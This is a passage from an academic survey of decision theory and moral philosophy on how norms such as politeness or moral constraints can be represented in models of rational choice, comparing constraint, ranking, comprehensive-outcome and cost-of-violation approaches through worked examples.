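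Xu (2007), in *Norm-Constrained Choices*, applies a single notion of rationalizability to several such rules, which represent norms that a person has internalized. One norm forbids choosing the unique best option, as in Baigent and Gaertner's rule. Another forbids choosing anything better than the median. A guest who prefers larger pieces and is offered five of different sizes would take the second largest under the first norm and the third largest under the second.

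### One basket, two models

The constraint model and the model that ranks permissible options first often give the same choices. Polite Pauline, who avoids taking the last fruit of any kind and otherwise wants a large one, is a convenient test. Suppose she looks at a basket of fruit that other guests are gradually emptying:

| What is in the basket | Permissible fruit | Choice under the constraint | Choice with permissible options ranked first |
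|---|---|---|---|
| One big banana, two medium apples, two small pears | Apples and pears | Either apple | Either apple |
| One big banana, one medium apple, two small pears | Pears | Either pear | Either pear |
| One big banana, one medium apple, one small pear | None | Nothing | The banana |

In the first row, the constraint removes the banana, and Pauline then chooses the apples because she prefers larger fruit. The ranking model keeps every option and ranks {medium, polite} for the apples above both {small, polite} for the pears and {big} for the banana.

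The ranking model and the constraint model agree on every menu that contains a permissible option, provided that they order the permissible options in the same way. In both models, the agent chooses a permissible option that is at least as good as every other permissible one. Choices from such menus therefore cannot show whether Pauline removes the banana from consideration or considers it and ranks it low.

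### When nothing is permissible

Bossert and Suzumura rule out the third basket by assuming that every menu contains at least one option the norm allows. This assumption is not very restrictive at a dinner party, where a guest can usually take nothing. If taking nothing is on the menu and counts as polite, it is the only permissible option at the third basket, and the constraint and ranking models both select it. The driver at the red light with the injured passenger has no such option, because refusing to decide amounts to waiting.

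Another response is to let the agent choose nothing. Bossert and Suzumura describe a model of this kind by Gaertner and Xu, based on an example of Sen's in which a government bans every newspaper except its own. A reader who might have picked the government paper from a full newsstand boycotts it when it is the only one left. The model represents the boycott as an empty choice set. One could instead add "buy no paper" to the menu, which would make the boycott an ordinary choice between two options. The empty set is more useful for an agent who refuses to choose than for the driver, who cannot refuse.

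Dietrich and List define Pauline's choices by a constraint that lapses when it would leave her with nothing. With this amendment, she chooses the banana in the third row under the constraint model too.

The constraint model cannot represent a guest who likes large fruit when taking it is polite but takes as little as possible when every choice is rude. If every choice is forbidden, the constraint lapses, and the model predicts that the guest will take the banana because he prefers large fruit. Forbidding only the banana and the apple would lead the model to predict the pear, but it would wrongly treat taking the last pear as permissible. The ranking model can treat all three choices as rude and still rank the pear first.

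The problem arises because N only divides options into forbidden and allowed, without degrees. A referee of Bossert and Suzumura's paper suggested a richer description, a relation that compares choosing x from one menu with choosing y from another by how well each choice conforms to the norm. Bossert and Suzumura treat this as an alternative way to state their own theory. The relation would also let a modeller say that an agent with no permissible option chooses the one that breaches the norm least.

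### Several norms at once

In the constraint model, the simplest way to combine two norms is to forbid whatever either of them forbids. This can rule out every option on a menu even when each norm alone permits at least one, as it does for the driver with the injured passenger.

The modeller can avoid this by applying the norms in order of importance and skipping any norm that would remove every remaining option. If morality comes first, the driver drives on. Such an agent makes the same choices as she would with a checklist in Dietrich and List's framework. But an ordered series of constraints cannot reproduce the choices of an agent who adds up weights, if morality outweighs law or manners alone but not both together. Morality would have to come first in the series, and it would then also rule out the legal and polite option that this agent prefers.

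Norms that depend on the menu raise a further problem, because what they forbid may change as options are removed. Suppose one norm forbids the biggest piece of cake and another forbids the piece with the most icing. Piece A is the biggest and has the most icing. Piece B is second in size and has the least icing, and piece C is the smallest and second in icing. Both norms forbid only A on the full menu, so B and C are permissible. But if the guest first removes the biggest piece and then removes whichever remaining piece has the most icing, she is left with B. If she applies the norms in the opposite order, she is left with C. In Bossert and Suzumura's approach, N always refers to the full menu, so the order makes no difference.

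Baigent (2007), in *Choice, norms and revealed preference*, studies lexical combinations of choice functions, in which one function takes priority over another and at least one represents a norm. He finds that the final choices may be consistent with maximizing a preference but need not be, and concludes that it is more fruitful to study particular classes of norms than norms in general. Whether a fixed ranking fits a person's choices depends on the kind of norm she follows. A vegetarian diner's norm removes the same dishes from every menu, so a ranking with the meat dishes at the bottom fits her choices as long as she always has something else to eat. No fixed ranking fits the choices of the guest at the cake plate, because the piece that her norm removes depends on which other pieces are there.

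### A reason or only a ranking

Dietrich and List call the constraint model "partly reason-based" because the norm explains why Pauline leaves the banana in the first basket, but not why she takes an apple rather than a pear. In the constraint model, she just prefers apples to pears. In their own model, she takes an apple because it is larger.

The difference matters for prediction. Suppose the next basket holds two medium plums and two small pears, and nobody has seen Pauline choose a plum. The norm allows all four fruits, so if she cares about size, she will take a plum. A preference inferred from her choices among apples, bananas and pears would not predict this, because it does not rank plums.

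A modeller can combine the two approaches by first removing what the norm forbids and then ranking the remaining options by their properties. But a reasons structure can be as uninformative as a bare preference. Dietrich and List show that their framework can reproduce any standard ranking if the list of properties includes one such as "being this option" for each option, and they concede that this would explain little. Pauline would then take the apple because it is that apple. Whether a model explains her choice among the permitted fruits therefore depends on which properties the modeller uses to describe them, and the constraint model does not specify these.

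## Writing the norm into the outcome

A guest who passes over the biggest piece of cake may just prefer one outcome to another, provided that outcomes are described fully enough to distinguish "eating the medium piece, politely" from "eating the big piece, greedily". She then ranks the outcomes and picks the best one available, exactly as in the standard theory. The modeller doesn't need to add a limit on what she may choose or a separate concern with the context.

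### Comprehensive outcomes

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Sen's paper *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. In its example, you arrive at a garden party and can easily tell which chair is the most comfortable. You would be delighted if the host put you in it, but if you have to choose for yourself, you take a plainer chair.

Sen calls the final state, in which each guest has a particular chair, the culmination outcome. A comprehensive outcome also includes the way that state came about, and in particular who did the choosing. Someone who recorded only culmination outcomes would infer from your choice that you like the plain chair better, and your delight at being given the comfortable one would then be puzzling. A ranking of comprehensive outcomes removes the puzzle:

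comfortable chair, assigned by the host ≻ plain chair, taken yourself ≻ comfortable chair, taken yourself

When nobody assigns the chairs, the plain one is your best option. Similarly, for the professor voting on the university reform, "reform after a proper procedure" and "reform after a breach" are different comprehensive outcomes, and she ranks the status quo between them.

There is a good case for including the norm in the description of an outcome. A chess player who wants to win usually does not want to win by cheating, so a dishonest victory would not give her the outcome she was after. Schwarz notes that economists often treat alternatives as coarse, context-independent things such as a biscuit, while people also care whether taking the biscuit would be polite. He thinks a realistic model needs alternatives that specify at least everything that matters to the agent. The standard tools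 also still apply, since a guest who is unsure whether more cake is coming can assign probabilities to "polite" and "greedy" outcomes and weigh them like any others.

Sen, who devised the standard counterexamples to choice theory, still defends consequential evaluation, as long as the consequences include acts and processes. In his 2000 paper *Consequential Evaluation and Practical Reason*, he discusses the warrior Arjuna, who hesitates before a battle in the Mahabharata because many people will die and he will have to kill some of them himself, including people he is fond of. Krishna tells him to do his duty regardless of the consequences. Sen thinks Arjuna is right to take the consequences seriously, and he counts Arjuna's own part in the killing among them.

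### Outcomes paired with menus and procedures

Suzumura and Xu turn part of this idea into a formal theory by ranking pairs (x, A), where x is the chosen option and A is the menu it came from. They define four types of agent, who differ in how much the size of the menu matters to them. Suppose you could watch a good film chosen from a list of two or a mediocre film chosen from a list of fifty:

- An extreme consequentialist ignores the lists and prefers the good film.
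- A strong consequentialist also prefers the good film, and would look at the length of the lists only if the films were equally good.
- A strong non-consequentialist prefers the mediocre film because the list is longer, and compares the films only when the lists are equally long.
- An extreme non-consequentialist prefers the longer list too, and does not care which film comes from it.

None of the four behaves like the polite guest. Suzumura and Xu characterize all of them with the help of an independence axiom. If z is on neither menu, then

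(x, A) ≽ (y, B) if and only if (x, A ∪ {z}) ≽ (y, B ∪ {z})

Let A and B both be the menu of a medium and a small piece of cake, and let z be the big piece. The polite guest with a sweet tooth prefers the small piece to the medium one when only those two are on the plate. The independence axiom requires her to keep that preference when the host adds the big piece, but she then switches to the medium one. Suzumura and Xu accept that the axiom is open to dispute and cite Sen's invitation to tea, in which an extra option reveals something about the host. But the guest violates the axiom without learning anything from the extra option. Pairs of options and menus can therefore describe her, but only in a theory that drops independence and accounts for which options are on the menu as well as how many there are.

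Lanzi (2004), in *On Contextually Embedded Choices*, retells an example of such a ranking from Baharad and Nitzan. A person who likes mangoes better than apples takes an apple from a basket of one mango and two apples, but takes a mango when there are two of each. From best to worst, the ranking is a mango from the larger basket, an apple from the larger basket, an apple from the smaller basket, and the mango from the smaller basket. Lanzi attributes the pattern to an appreciation of freedom of choice. That might explain why everything from the larger basket comes first, but explaining why the apple ranks above the mango in the smaller basket requires an appeal to manners or something like them.

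The example also raises the question of how the ranking of pairs relates to the person's ordinary taste in fruit. If the two rankings had to agree whenever the basket was the same, she would rank the mango above the apple in both baskets, and the ranking of pairs would no longer reflect her politeness. But if they need not agree at all, her taste in fruit places no limit on what she might choose. Lanzi considers it a deep problem for theories of this type that a concern for freedom is hard to combine with some compatibility between the two rankings.

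In *Procedural choice*, Gaertner and Xu (2004) study agents whose choices depend on how the options came about or on whether other options are available. They use choice functions instead of a ranking of pairs, and they let an agent who objects to the procedure refuse to choose. For example, a reader may boycott the only newspaper that the government has left on sale. A ranking would have to represent her refusal as another outcome, "no paper, in protest", placed above "the government's paper, after the ban".

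Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2011), in *Choice, Internal Consistency and Rationality*, offer a general framework for the criticisms of the classical theory, and Dietrich and List explain how it treats context. The modeller takes all pairs of an option and a context and groups those that do not differ in any relevant way. Each group is one refined option. If the options are fruits in a basket and context never matters, all pairs with the same fruit form one group, so the refined options are the fruits themselves. Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, so the modeller needs two groups for each fruit, one for baskets that hold another of the same kind and one for baskets that do not. A ranking of these refined options fits her choices, which look irrational when described only as choices among fruits.

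### Consequentializing moral theories

Moral philosophers have used the same method on a larger scale. To consequentialize a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that the theory permits an act exactly when no available act has a better outcome. Whatever the theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right becomes relevant to how good the outcome is. For example, if the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad feature of the outcome.

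Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore have both argued that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. In his 2007 paper *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, Portmore explains why one might want such a counterpart. Many people find it hard to believe that morality could require them to choose a worse outcome over a better one, but they also believe that some acts are wrong even when they prevent greater harm. A suitable ranking of outcomes would let them keep both beliefs.

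The ranking usually has to differ from person to person. In Dietrich and List's version of Williams's case, Jim can kill one innocent person or let the captain kill ten. If killings are bad in the same way for everyone, ten are worse than one and Jim should shoot. A theory that lets Jim refuse needs to rank his killing one person as worse, for him, than the captain's killing ten, and it needs a different ranking for the captain. Dreier and Portmore both accept such agent-relative rankings. A ban on breaking a promise now, even to prevent yourself from breaking two next week, requires a ranking that is also relative to time.

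Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the method has limits. He breaks consequentialism down into three conditions and describes moral theories that violate each. One condition is that the same ranking applies to every agent, which excludes egoism and the theory that lets Jim refuse. Another is that there are no moral dilemmas, since a ranking that compares every pair of options on a finite menu always has a top-ranked option. The third, which Brown calls dominance, connects a theory's verdicts in different choice situations. One of his examples of a theory that resists consequentializing is satisficing utilitarianism, on which an act only has to produce enough welfare compared with the alternatives.

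Dietrich and List reach a similar conclusion and add that agent-relative rankings are not enough. Such rankings can accommodate Jim, but not the rule about cake, which is the same for every guest and depends on the menu. Dietrich and List also describe an abstract pattern that no transitive ranking can match if the options have the same relevant properties on every menu. Three options, x, y and z, are always permissible, except that y is wrong whenever x is available. A ranking that matched this pattern would have y tied with z and z tied with x, but x above y.

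A rescue case by the philosopher Joe Horton has this pattern. Two children are about to die in a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child, or save both, and either rescue would crush your arms. Many people think that you may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, and that you may save both, but that it would be wrong to save only one. If you could reach only one child, saving that child would be permissible.

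A consequentializer can separate "saving the only child within reach" from "saving one child and leaving another whom you could have saved without further harm to yourself". This seems to be a real difference between the outcomes, and it restores a transitive ranking. But the new ranking still ties doing nothing with saving both children, and hardly anyone believes that those outcomes are equally good. Portmore's *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011) handles optional sacrifices of this kind with two rankings, one based on moral reasons and the other on all the agent's reasons. Roughly, an act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Saving both children ranks above saving one on both rankings. It also ranks above doing nothing on the moral ranking, but it need not on the other, because of the harm to your arms. This fits the verdicts well, though it gives up the idea that a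 single ranking settles what is permissible.

### When each option occurs only once

Once the modeller may put anything into the outcome, most of Brown's limits disappear, and so does the content of the theory. Dietrich and List show this with a construction that works for any agent at all, and they credit Bhattacharyya and colleagues with a more elaborate version. Replace each option x in a context K by the pair (x, K), read as "x, chosen in K". Each new option now occurs in one context only. Then define

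u(x, K) = 1 if the agent chooses x in K, and u(x, K) = 0 otherwise

In every context, the options with the highest value are exactly those that the agent chooses. Conflicts cannot arise, because they require the same options to come up in two contexts, and no option comes up in more than one.

The diner chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies when he hears that crème caramel is also available. On the first menu, u assigns 1 to "pie, when the alternative is brownies" and 0 to "brownies, when the alternative is pie". On the longer menu, it assigns 1 to the brownies and 0 to the other two desserts. The diner now maximizes u, but so would someone who ordered by rolling dice, if the observer assigned the values after seeing the orders. The construction also can't predict what the diner will order from a new menu, because every option on it is new and has no value until he has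 ordered.

Lanzi reports a related theorem by the economist Donald Katzner, who adds a cultural context to each option and proves that, with suitable contexts, any choice function becomes rationalizable. Katzner regards this as progress because choices that looked irrational turn out to be rational given a person's culture. But the theorem applies to every choice function, whether or not culture influenced the choices.

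Philosophers who take outcomes to be whole possible worlds face this problem from the start. A world includes the alternatives the agent turned down, so for any given choice, a world can be available from only one menu. Even then, one of Brown's limits remains. If a theory forbids every option in some context, no ranking that compares all of them can reproduce that verdict, because at least one option will rank at the top.

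A modeller can describe the options in many ways that are finer than the plain options but coarser than the pairs (x, K). Suppose a guest always takes exactly one piece, and the plate can hold any two of the big, medium and small pieces or all three. She then has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice. How many of them fit some ranking depends on how finely the modeller describes the pieces. The number of options below includes those that arise when only one piece is on the plate.

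| Description of an option | Number of options | Patterns that fit some ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The piece alone | 3 | 6 of 24 |
| The piece, and whether it is the largest on the plate | 5 | 10 of 24 |
| The piece and the whole menu | 12 | 24 of 24 |

The pattern of the polite guest with a sweet tooth is among the ten in the middle row but not the six in the top row. A ranking of the five refined options is still easy to refute. Suppose a guest takes the medium piece when all three are available, but the big piece when only the medium and big ones are left. No such ranking fits, because "medium, not the largest" and "big, the largest" are available both times and the guest reverses her choice between them. The middle description therefore explains the polite guest and excludes fourteen other patterns.

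The property model can become empty in the same way. Dietrich and List consider the property "being x in context K" for every option x and every context K in which x is available. Each property belongs to exactly one option in one context. If all these properties are salient in every context, and "being x in K" ranks at least as high as "being y in K" whenever the agent chooses x in K while y is available, the resulting reasons structure can generate any choice function. The axioms whose violation would normally refute the model hold automatically, because no two options share a bundle of properties and no bundle is available in two contexts. The modeller could explain the diner's choice of brownies only by saying that the diner preferred brownies-on-that-menu to pie-on-that-menu.

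Neither model has an advantage here. With the list "big", "medium", "small" and "largest on the plate", the property model fits the same ten patterns as the ranking of five refined options. Dietrich and List accept that their theory needs an assumption about which properties may go on the list, but point out that the standard theory also needs one about what counts as an option, though economists seldom state it.

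They compare the situation to an episode in astronomy. When Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's theory, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, was pulling Mercury off course. There was no such planet, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit. But Le Verrier had earlier explained the irregular orbit of Uranus in the same way, and astronomers found Neptune where he told them to look. Both proposals were respectable because one could check them without relying on the orbit they were meant to explain. The same standard seems right for outcomes. "Medium, the largest on the plate" is a reasonable description if the guest mentions greed when asked, or if she also avoids the largest portion of soup. There is no similar independent evidence for the description "Brownies, when crème caramel is available".

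### Broome's rule

John Broome proposed a principle for deciding which differences between outcomes should count. In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, he imagines Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers the Alps to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly, so his preferences form a cycle. Maurice could defend them by saying that staying at home after turning down the Alps is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. If he may always make this defence, the requirement that preferences be transitive excludes nothing.

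Broome answers that outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence therefore depends on whether avoiding cowardice is a reason to care which trip he has turned down. For the polite guest, the rule distinguishes taking the medium piece when it is the largest from taking it when it is not, because only the first is rude. It does not distinguish brownies on the shorter menu from brownies on the longer one, so the diner remains inconsistent unless he can infer something about the kitchen from the crème caramel.

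The rule also helps with the shopper whom classical music nudges towards an expensive wine. The music gives her no reason to want the wine, even though one could describe her as preferring "expensive wine, bought to classical music". In later work, which Lanzi discusses, Broome distinguishes the objects of a preference from its causes. The music causes her preference, just as a strict upbringing may cause the guest's. But the rudeness of taking the largest piece belongs to the object of the guest's preference, because it is part of what the guest wants to avoid.

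Applying the rule requires a judgement about which preferences are rational, and that judgement cannot come from the choices themselves. The rule therefore cannot be used to test people for consistency without taking a view on what is worth wanting. This is in line with Sen's attack on internal consistency.

A greater difficulty is that Broome's rule is better suited to criticising choices than to describing them. Suppose a superstitious man refuses any seat that would make him the thirteenth at the table. If there is no good reason to care about thirteen, the rule treats taking the seat as the same outcome whether he is twelfth or thirteenth, so his choices count as inconsistent. This may be a fair criticism of him, but a host who wants to predict where he will sit should treat the outcomes as different. Schwarz's standard, which asks whether the agent cares about the difference, is better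 for describing people. Dietrich and List likewise look for properties that could plausibly make a psychological difference. Either way, the modeller needs evidence about the agent beyond the choices that the model is supposed to explain.

Some of that evidence can come from further choices. The guest's choices at a single plate never directly compare "medium, when it is the largest" with "medium, when it is not", because only one of the two can be available there. But people can sometimes choose which situation they face. At the garden party, you might hang back until the host starts seating people. This would show that you prefer the comfortable chair when someone else assigns it, which is the part of Sen's ranking that your choices among the chairs could not reveal. The evidence is imperfect, because hanging back in the hope of getting the best chair is also a little greedy.

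A moral theory also risks circularity. If an outcome is worse because it contains a wrong act, its badness cannot explain why the act was wrong. A consequentializer can avoid this by including in the outcome the features that make the act wrong, such as the broken promise, but not the wrongness itself. Someone who is only describing the polite guest does not face this problem, because etiquette determines what is rude before the guest ranks anything.

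### Whether the dispute is verbal

If the two models can fit the same patterns of choice, economists and philosophers may be arguing only about words. Dietrich and List give this suspicion some support in a footnote, where they observe that their model can be read in two ways. Either the agent has fixed preferences over options as she perceives them, and those perceived options change with the context, or the options stay the same and her preferences change. On the first reading, the polite guest has one stable ranking of richly described options, which is very close to what Sen proposed.

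Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of "consequentialist". Dietrich and List separate two ideas that the word often combines, calling a theory consequentialist if only option properties matter, and teleological if it selects the best options according to a reflexive and transitive ranking, whatever that ranking is based on. The polite guest is then teleological but not consequentialist. Dreier and Portmore's claim is more plausible as a claim about teleology, and Dietrich and List are unsure whether many plausible moral theories cannot be expressed as a transitive ranking once the relevant properties are included. They worry that if a definition of consequentialism admits more and more facts about the context, it would end up including every theory their framework can represent.

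Dietrich and List's definition depends on this dispute more than it appears to, though. An option's description has to include all the consequences of choosing it, so someone who sincerely counts "having been greedy" as a consequence will include it in the description and then, applying the definition, classify the guest as a consequentialist.

Defining options without their context still has a practical advantage. It lets us ask whether the medium piece of cake, which is permissible now, would remain so if the big piece were gone. That question is easy to understand, but it is hard to state if the medium piece becomes a different option whenever the other pieces change. Dietrich and List add that a modeller cannot know in advance which features the agent will notice, so it makes sense to start with pieces of cake that everyone can identify and infer those features from there.

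The remaining disagreement is about explanation. Dreier, in his 2011 paper *In Defense of Consequentializing*, sees little at stake between theories that agree on every verdict. Dietrich and List compare this to an instrumentalist view of science, on which a theory only has to fit the observations, so two theories with the same predictions are equally good. They side with the realists, who think that at most one of two rival explanations can be true. Portmore, though sympathetic to consequentializing, agrees with them. He holds that a moral theory should specify what makes acts right, so two theories can differ even if they agree on which acts are right.

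Imagine two people who would both refuse to lie even to prevent five other people from lying. One thinks that her own lie would be the worst possible outcome from her standpoint. The other thinks that she owes the truth to the person in front of her, and has no view about which outcome is worse. Given a suitable agent-relative ranking of outcomes, they will make the same choice in every possible case. Dreier's position is easiest to accept if one cares only about what they will do. The person they are speaking to may well also want to know whether she is owed the truth, and will find the position much harder to accept.

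## Norm-breaking as a cost to be weighed

Some guests follow the rule at most parties but will be rude if the slice is large enough. Their behaviour fits neither a model that limits what they may choose nor one that gives permissible options absolute priority. Experimental economists usually model such people by treating a breach of a norm as a cost that differs from person to person and can be outweighed by a large enough gain.

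### Payoff minus cost

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2020), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, study norms about what people ought to do, as opposed to what they usually do. They give an agent the following utility for an outcome c:

w(c) = u(c) + φ η(c)

Here u(c) is the utility the agent gets from the material payoff, such as money or cake. η(c), called the normative valence of c, measures how appropriate people in general consider the outcome, on a scale from −1 (the least appropriate available outcome) to 1 (the most appropriate). The agent's norm sensitivity, φ, is zero if the agent cares only about the payoff and increases with how much the agent cares about norms.

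To write this as a cost, let v(c) = 1 − η(c) be the size of the violation. The utility is then u(c) + φ − φ v(c), and since the φ in the middle is the same for every option, the agent chooses whatever maximizes

u(c) − φ v(c)

that is, material payoff minus norm sensitivity times the size of the violation.

Suppose you can share a sum of 10 equally with a stranger or keep all of it. Sharing violates no norm, and keeping everything is a violation of size 1. If φ is your sensitivity to norms, sharing is worth 5 to you and keeping everything is worth 10 − φ. You therefore share if φ is above 5, keep everything if it is below 5, and are indifferent if it is exactly 5. If the sum doubles to 20 and the violation is still of size 1, sharing is worth 10 and keeping everything is worth 20 − φ, so the switching point rises to 10. Someone with a φ of 7 would share the 10 but keep all of the 20.

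The guest at the cake plate can behave in the same way. Let the big, medium and small pieces be worth 3, 2 and 1 to her, let taking the biggest piece on offer be a violation of size 1, and let φ be 1.5. She takes the medium piece when all three are on offer, since 2 is more than 3 − 1.5. She takes the small piece when the big one is gone, since 1 is more than 2 − 1.5. These choices match those of the polite guest with a sweet tooth, but if the big piece were worth 4 to her, she would take it, since 4 − 1.5 is more than 2.

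Because the model treats some violations as more serious than others, it also covers people who have no permissible option. The driver at the red light with the injured passenger can weigh breaking the law against failing the passenger, and choose the less serious violation.

The doubling result assumed that keeping 20 is no worse a violation than keeping 10. If it is twice as bad, keeping 20 is worth 20 − 2φ, and the switching point stays at 5. The model's predictions therefore depend on how one measures the severity of a violation.

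### Where the size of a violation comes from

As in the constraint model, evidence about the norm must come from something other than the agent's choices. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, get it by asking other people. Their raters read about a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum with a recipient who has no say, and rate every possible division on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Krupka and Weber convert these ratings into scores of −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. At the end, the experimenter draws one division at random and pays a bonus to each rater whose rating of it matches the most common one in the session. A rater who sees nothing wrong with keeping everything therefore does best to report what she expects the others to answer. A separate group then plays the game for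 money.

Raters could match each other's answers by some other means, such as all choosing the middle of the scale, so Krupka and Weber left out a neutral category. Self-interest does not seem to shape the ratings. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that ratings did not depend on whether the rater was a dictator, a recipient or a disinterested third party.

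Kimbrough and Vostroknutov have a different complaint. If researchers ask about the norm afresh in each setting, nothing in the theory restricts how norms vary from one setting to the next. They propose to derive the norm from the outcomes available. Suppose outcome c comes about when b was also possible. A person's dissatisfaction with c on account of b is the utility they missed, or zero if b would have been no better for them:

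d(c, b) = max{u(b) − u(c), 0}

Adding this up over every possible b, and then over everyone affected, gives the total dissatisfaction with c. The outcome with the smallest total has a valence of 1, the one with the largest has −1, and the rest lie between them in proportion.

Suppose a dictator divides $10 between herself and a recipient in whole dollars, and each dollar is worth 1. If she keeps everything, she has nothing to regret, but the recipient could have had $1 to $10 more, which adds up to 55. If she gives $5, each of them could have had $1 to $5 more, which adds up to 15 each and 30 together. No other division has a lower total. Equal sharing is therefore the norm, although the calculation uses only each person's wish for more money.

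The theory and the raters agree about the best and worst of the divisions that leave the dictator with at least half, but not about the ones between:

| Gift out of $10 | Average rating | Derived valence |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| $1 | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| $2 | −0.44 | 0.28 |
| $3 | −0.16 | 0.68 |
| $4 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| $5 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

With the derived valences, a dictator's gift grows gradually with her norm sensitivity, φ. She starts giving when φ passes about 1.4, but gives the full $5 only when φ is above 12.5, because the last dollar improves the valence by only 0.08. With the ratings, she gives nothing until φ reaches about 3, and then gives the full $5. Since the most common gifts in such experiments are nothing and half, the ratings seem to match the pattern of giving better.

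Ellingsen and Mohlin (2022), in *A Model of Social Duties*, derive the cost from what the recipient is entitled to. Duties of justice forbid giving people less than their entitlement, and duties of charity ask one to promote what the community values, which here is a mixture of efficiency and equality. The entitlement is a compromise between "right" and "might":

entitlement = β × (payoff in the ideal outcome) + (1 − β) × (payoff if the decider is selfish)

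In the dictator game the ideal gift is $5 and the selfish gift is nothing, so the recipient is entitled to 5β dollars. If β is 0.6, the recipient is entitled to $3, and a gift of $1 does $2 of harm. The decider's utility is her payoff minus the product of her dutifulness, δ, and her blame, which combines this harm with any shortfall in charity. With Ellingsen and Mohlin's illustrative weights, she gives nothing if δ is below 2/3, exactly $3 if it is between 2/3 and 2, and $5 if it is above 2. People with quite different levels of dutifulness can therefore give the same amount. People may also give different amounts because they disagree about β, and Ellingsen and Mohlin think such disagreement is likely in a situation as unfamiliar as a dictator game.

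The two theories predict different effects of doubling the stakes. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's valences always run from −1 to 1, so doubling every payoff leaves them unchanged and doubles the switching point. Ellingsen and Mohlin measure harm in the same units as the payoff, so harm doubles along with the gain and the decider behaves as before. Krupka and Weber estimate that people will give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately, but their estimate comes from games over small sums and doesn't show whether the figure would rise with the stakes.

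Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's theory also cannot represent norms about how an outcome is reached. It derives valences from the payoffs of final outcomes, so it would assign the same valence to a university reform whether or not the dean had followed the procedures. Modelling the professor who votes against the reform only after a breach requires a measure that applies to actions. Krupka and Weber's ratings can provide one, since they allow two actions with the same outcome to fall under different norms. For example, their raters judged leaving the other person with $2 more harshly when it meant taking $3 than when it meant giving $2.

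### Options nobody takes

A formula such as u(c) − φ v(c) produces a fixed ranking of the options, as ordinary utility maximization does, if the size of the violation depends on the option alone, as with the vegetarian's norm. But both of the theories above let the size depend on what else the agent could have done, so the ranking can change with the options available.

You now have three options: share 10 equally, keep it all, or give it all away. Under Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's method, sharing produces a total dissatisfaction of 10, because each of you could have had 5 more. Keeping everything produces 15, because the recipient could have had 5 more if you had shared and 10 more if you had given everything away. Giving everything away also produces 15, because you miss out on the same amounts. Sharing therefore has a valence of 1 and the other two have −1, which makes each of them a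 violation of size 2. If your norm sensitivity is 4, you share, because sharing is worth 5, keeping is worth 10 − 8 = 2, and giving everything away is worth 0 − 8 = −8.

If you can no longer give everything away, which you were never going to do, sharing leaves you 5 short of what you could have had, and keeping everything leaves the recipient 5 short. Because these totals are equal, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov assign both outcomes a valence of 1. Keeping everything no longer violates a norm, so you do it. Your two choices violate condition α in the same way as the polite guest's, and no fixed ranking of the options fits them both.

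Keeping the whole sum hardly seems blameless just because the only alternative is to share it equally. The theory gives this result because, with two outcomes, the norm is the one with the larger total utility, and here the totals are the same. If a person's second 5 is worth less to them than their first, equal sharing has the larger total and becomes the norm on the short menu too. The example still shows that someone who maximizes a number can respond to the context if the context helps determine the number.

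Ellingsen and Mohlin's entitlements have the same feature. Suppose the dictator may also take up to $10 of the recipient's own money. This makes the selfish outcome worse for the recipient, which lowers the recipient's entitlement from 5β to 15β − 10. If β is 0.8, the entitlement falls from $4 to $2. A dictator who gives what she thinks she owes will therefore give $2 less when she could take money, even though she takes none. Experiments have found that people give less when taking is possible.

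In Dietrich and List's terms, this agent cares about the payoff, which is an option property, and the size of the violation, which is a relational property. The agent ranks bundles by a weighted sum of the two, so the cost model is a special case of Dietrich and List's model. It excludes holistic rankings because the payoff counts the same whether or not there is a violation.

### Norms without a price

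As long as φ is finite, for every violation there is a gain large enough to outweigh it. If φ is 5, any gain above 5 outweighs a violation of size 1, and any gain above 5,000 outweighs a violation of size 1,000. Some norms do not seem to work like this. Most people who would refuse five million dollars to torture a child would also refuse fifty million, and would not say they refused because the offer was too low. A model that gives permissible options absolute priority seems to describe their choices better.

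People's choices alone would not establish that they give a norm priority over any gain. If no gain on offer is ever larger than G, and no violation is smaller than v, an agent whose norm sensitivity exceeds G/v will never break the norm, so she chooses exactly like someone who gives it priority. However many bribes a person turns down, she might still accept a larger one. But if she accepts even one bribe, she does not give the norm priority.

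Even absolute priority can be written as a numerical utility. Let the value of a payoff m, which is never negative, be m/(1 + m), and subtract 1 if the act is impermissible. This value rises with m but stays below 1, so a permissible act never scores below zero and an impermissible one always does. Both views can therefore use numbers, and they differ in whether gains can add up to more than the penalty for a violation.

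Priority is much less attractive for minor norms. A guest who gave table manners priority would leave the last biscuit on the plate even if a diabetic friend urgently needed sugar. The natural reply is that good manners permit taking the biscuit in an emergency, so the guest can help the friend without breaking any norm. Many moral philosophers similarly think that serious constraints hold only until enough is at stake. An agent can then give absolute priority to what is permissible, but only because what is permissible already depends on weighing the norm against the stakes.

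### Permissibility under risk

People often have to act without knowing whether they are breaking a norm. The cost model then multiplies the cost of the violation by the probability that it is one. If your norm sensitivity is 7 and you think there is a 50 per cent chance that keeping the 10 is a violation of size 1, keeping is worth 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 to you, more than the 5 from sharing. At 80 per cent, keeping is worth only 4.4, so you share.

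Absolute priority is harder to apply under risk. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting the skier, and you do not know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose morality forbids killing an innocent person whatever the consequences, but allows killing an attacker to defend his victims. How likely must the skier's innocence be before you may no longer shoot?

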